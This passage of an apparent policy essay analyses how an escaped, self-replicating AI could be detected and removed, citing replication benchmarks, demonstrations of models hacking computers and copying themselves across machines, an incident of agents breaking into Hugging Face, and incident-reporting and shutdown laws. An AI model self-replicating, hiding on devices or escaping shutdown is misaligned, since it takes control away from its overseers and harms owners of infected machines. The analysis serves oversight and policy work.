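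Both the vermin and the hunter would have to break into other people's computers, so even a successful release would mean a worldwide infection. The designers could include a way to switch the vermin off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. The more basic problem is that a hunter may need as much independence as the AI it is fighting. That would make it hard to control, but restricting it enough to keep control might cause it to lose. Its main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

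Vermeer considers counter-AI software more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. He suggests releasing it first, then restricting the internet, and using electromagnetic pulses only as an absolute last resort. The order matters because the software can't easily follow the escaped AI across a disconnected network, and pulses could destroy the data centres the software runs on.

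Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore very important. The first conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. It doesn't rule out removing a weaker system, or a strong one that had reached only a few places, especially since he excluded the local measures people would probably try first.

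### What an escaped copy would need

Vermeer's concern about an AI that spreads over the internet and coordinates its copies draws partly on METR's rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024. Researchers have since measured how capable models are of doing this.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from AISI, divides replication into four abilities. The system has to obtain resources such as money and computing power, get its own weights, start a copy on another machine and keep that copy running for a long time. The five models in the original tests could do many of the individual tasks but were not a credible threat. They had particular trouble passing the identity checks that financial companies require and setting up lasting copies.

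According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of these tasks, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later stages of copying themselves and staying in place. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025), another set of replication tests, also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models losing track of what they were doing.

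In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research reported a demonstration of the whole sequence. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes how a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba spread through four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The model succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was installing an Alibaba model because it had no access to its own weights.

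The researchers had told the models to do this and had planted security flaws for them to find. One expert told Futurism, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that he knew of no case outside a laboratory. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI getting out of control. That ranking is reasonable for present systems, although a criminal could also start a replicating AI and then lose control of it.

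Anthropic published the most recent results in October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether models could replicate themselves using cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if these models kept improving at their past rate.

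They add that such a system would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, but that it might spread slowly, taking days to double.

### Perfect prevention or early detection

The chance of a lasting escape is the chance that an AI gets out multiplied by the chance that people then fail to remove it. Developers have to prevent every escape if nobody can remove an escaped AI, but if escaped copies are weak and removable, it may be better to spend money on finding them quickly than on making isolation slightly stricter.

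If a laboratory has a 5% chance of an escape each year and removal fails one time in ten, the yearly chance of a lasting escape is 0.5%. If earlier detection reduced removal failures to one in a hundred, that chance would fall to 0.05%. To achieve the same through better isolation, the laboratory would have to cut the chance of an escape from 5% to 0.5%. But if removal nearly always fails once an AI has spread worldwide, as Vermeer fears, earlier detection helps only if it comes before the AI has spread that far.

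Growth makes the timing important. Suppose one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days, with nothing to slow it down. (Zhou and Freeman give only "days", so the three is an assumption.)

| Time since the escape | Copies |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 |
| 15 days | 32 |
| 1 month | About 1,000 |
| 2 months | About 1 million |

To reduce the number of copies, defenders would have to remove more than about a fifth of them each day. That is easy with five copies, but with a million it means cleaning over 200,000 machines a day. Defenders would also have to find every copy, because any that remained could start spreading again. The developers in the 2026 incidents took between a week and several months to discover what their models had done. In this example, there would be a handful of copies after a week, but far more than anyone could remove after several months.

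The copies easiest to hide would also tend to be the weakest. A very large model needs specialised computers that are expensive and use a lot of power, so their owner has a good chance of noticing the model and can turn them off. A small model could stay hidden on a neglected television box but would be slower and less able to plan. This makes early detection more likely for today's systems. The argument weakens as small models improve, or if a large model can pay for computing power under a false identity and so look like an ordinary customer.

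Removal also achieves less against an open model, because somebody could download it and start again.

Responders also have to establish who or what is responsible for an attack. This was one of the main needs of participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a robot insurgency, who played senior US officials advising the president after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. In July, Hugging Face announced a break-in without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

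*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a different approach, protecting the infrastructure an AI might attack, wherever the AI comes from. If this worked against a superintelligence, it would also protect people from stolen models, open models and companies trying to seize power. A laboratory's own containment can't protect against any of these. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, the argument for this approach is more convincing for weaker systems, because ordinary security improvements would leave a replicating AI with fewer machines to infect.

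### Duties to report an incident

The law could help with detection by requiring developers to tell a government promptly when they lose control of a model. The main rules differ in how long they give developers to report this.

| Rule | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
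| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary; open for signature since 2025 |

The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the California deadlines, and *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes New York's. New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

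California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If a developer took a week to notice an escape and then took all 15 days to report it, the state would hear about it on day 22. By then there would be about 160 copies in the example above. With a 72-hour deadline, the state would hear by day 10, when there would be about ten copies.

A developer may not have to report an escape if nobody has been hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. New York uses the same condition, and applies it to stolen weights too. An escape without injuries would have to be reported only if it met some other part of the definition. This seems a poor rule, because an escape is easiest to stop before it has hurt anyone.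 The EU code is better because developers who sign it agree to report serious security breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights.

The state laws also don't cover small models. New York's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Palisade's replicating model, would therefore have to train on roughly 600 trillion tokens to be covered, far more than developers normally use. The threshold makes sense for laws about the most capable systems, but it leaves out some of the models most likely to spread through household devices.

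The text that the California Legislature passed requires an incident report to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must separately send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Both states keep incident reports out of public records, although California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it could also stop a warning from reaching the companies whose machines an escaped AI would infect next.

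### Duties to recall a model or shut it down

Neither state law requires a developer to be able to recall a model or shut it down. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

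California came close to such a rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their largest models, though only the copies they controlled. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a particular general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. The Act does not require every model to be recallable.

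A shutdown rule would be most useful in the hours before an escape, while the developer still controls the machines. It would make developers build and test a shutdown switch in advance and decide who may use it. Extending the rule to every copy would in effect ban open weights. The extension also wouldn't help with a copy that had already escaped, because the law couldn't reach whoever was running it, if anyone was, to order them to turn it off.
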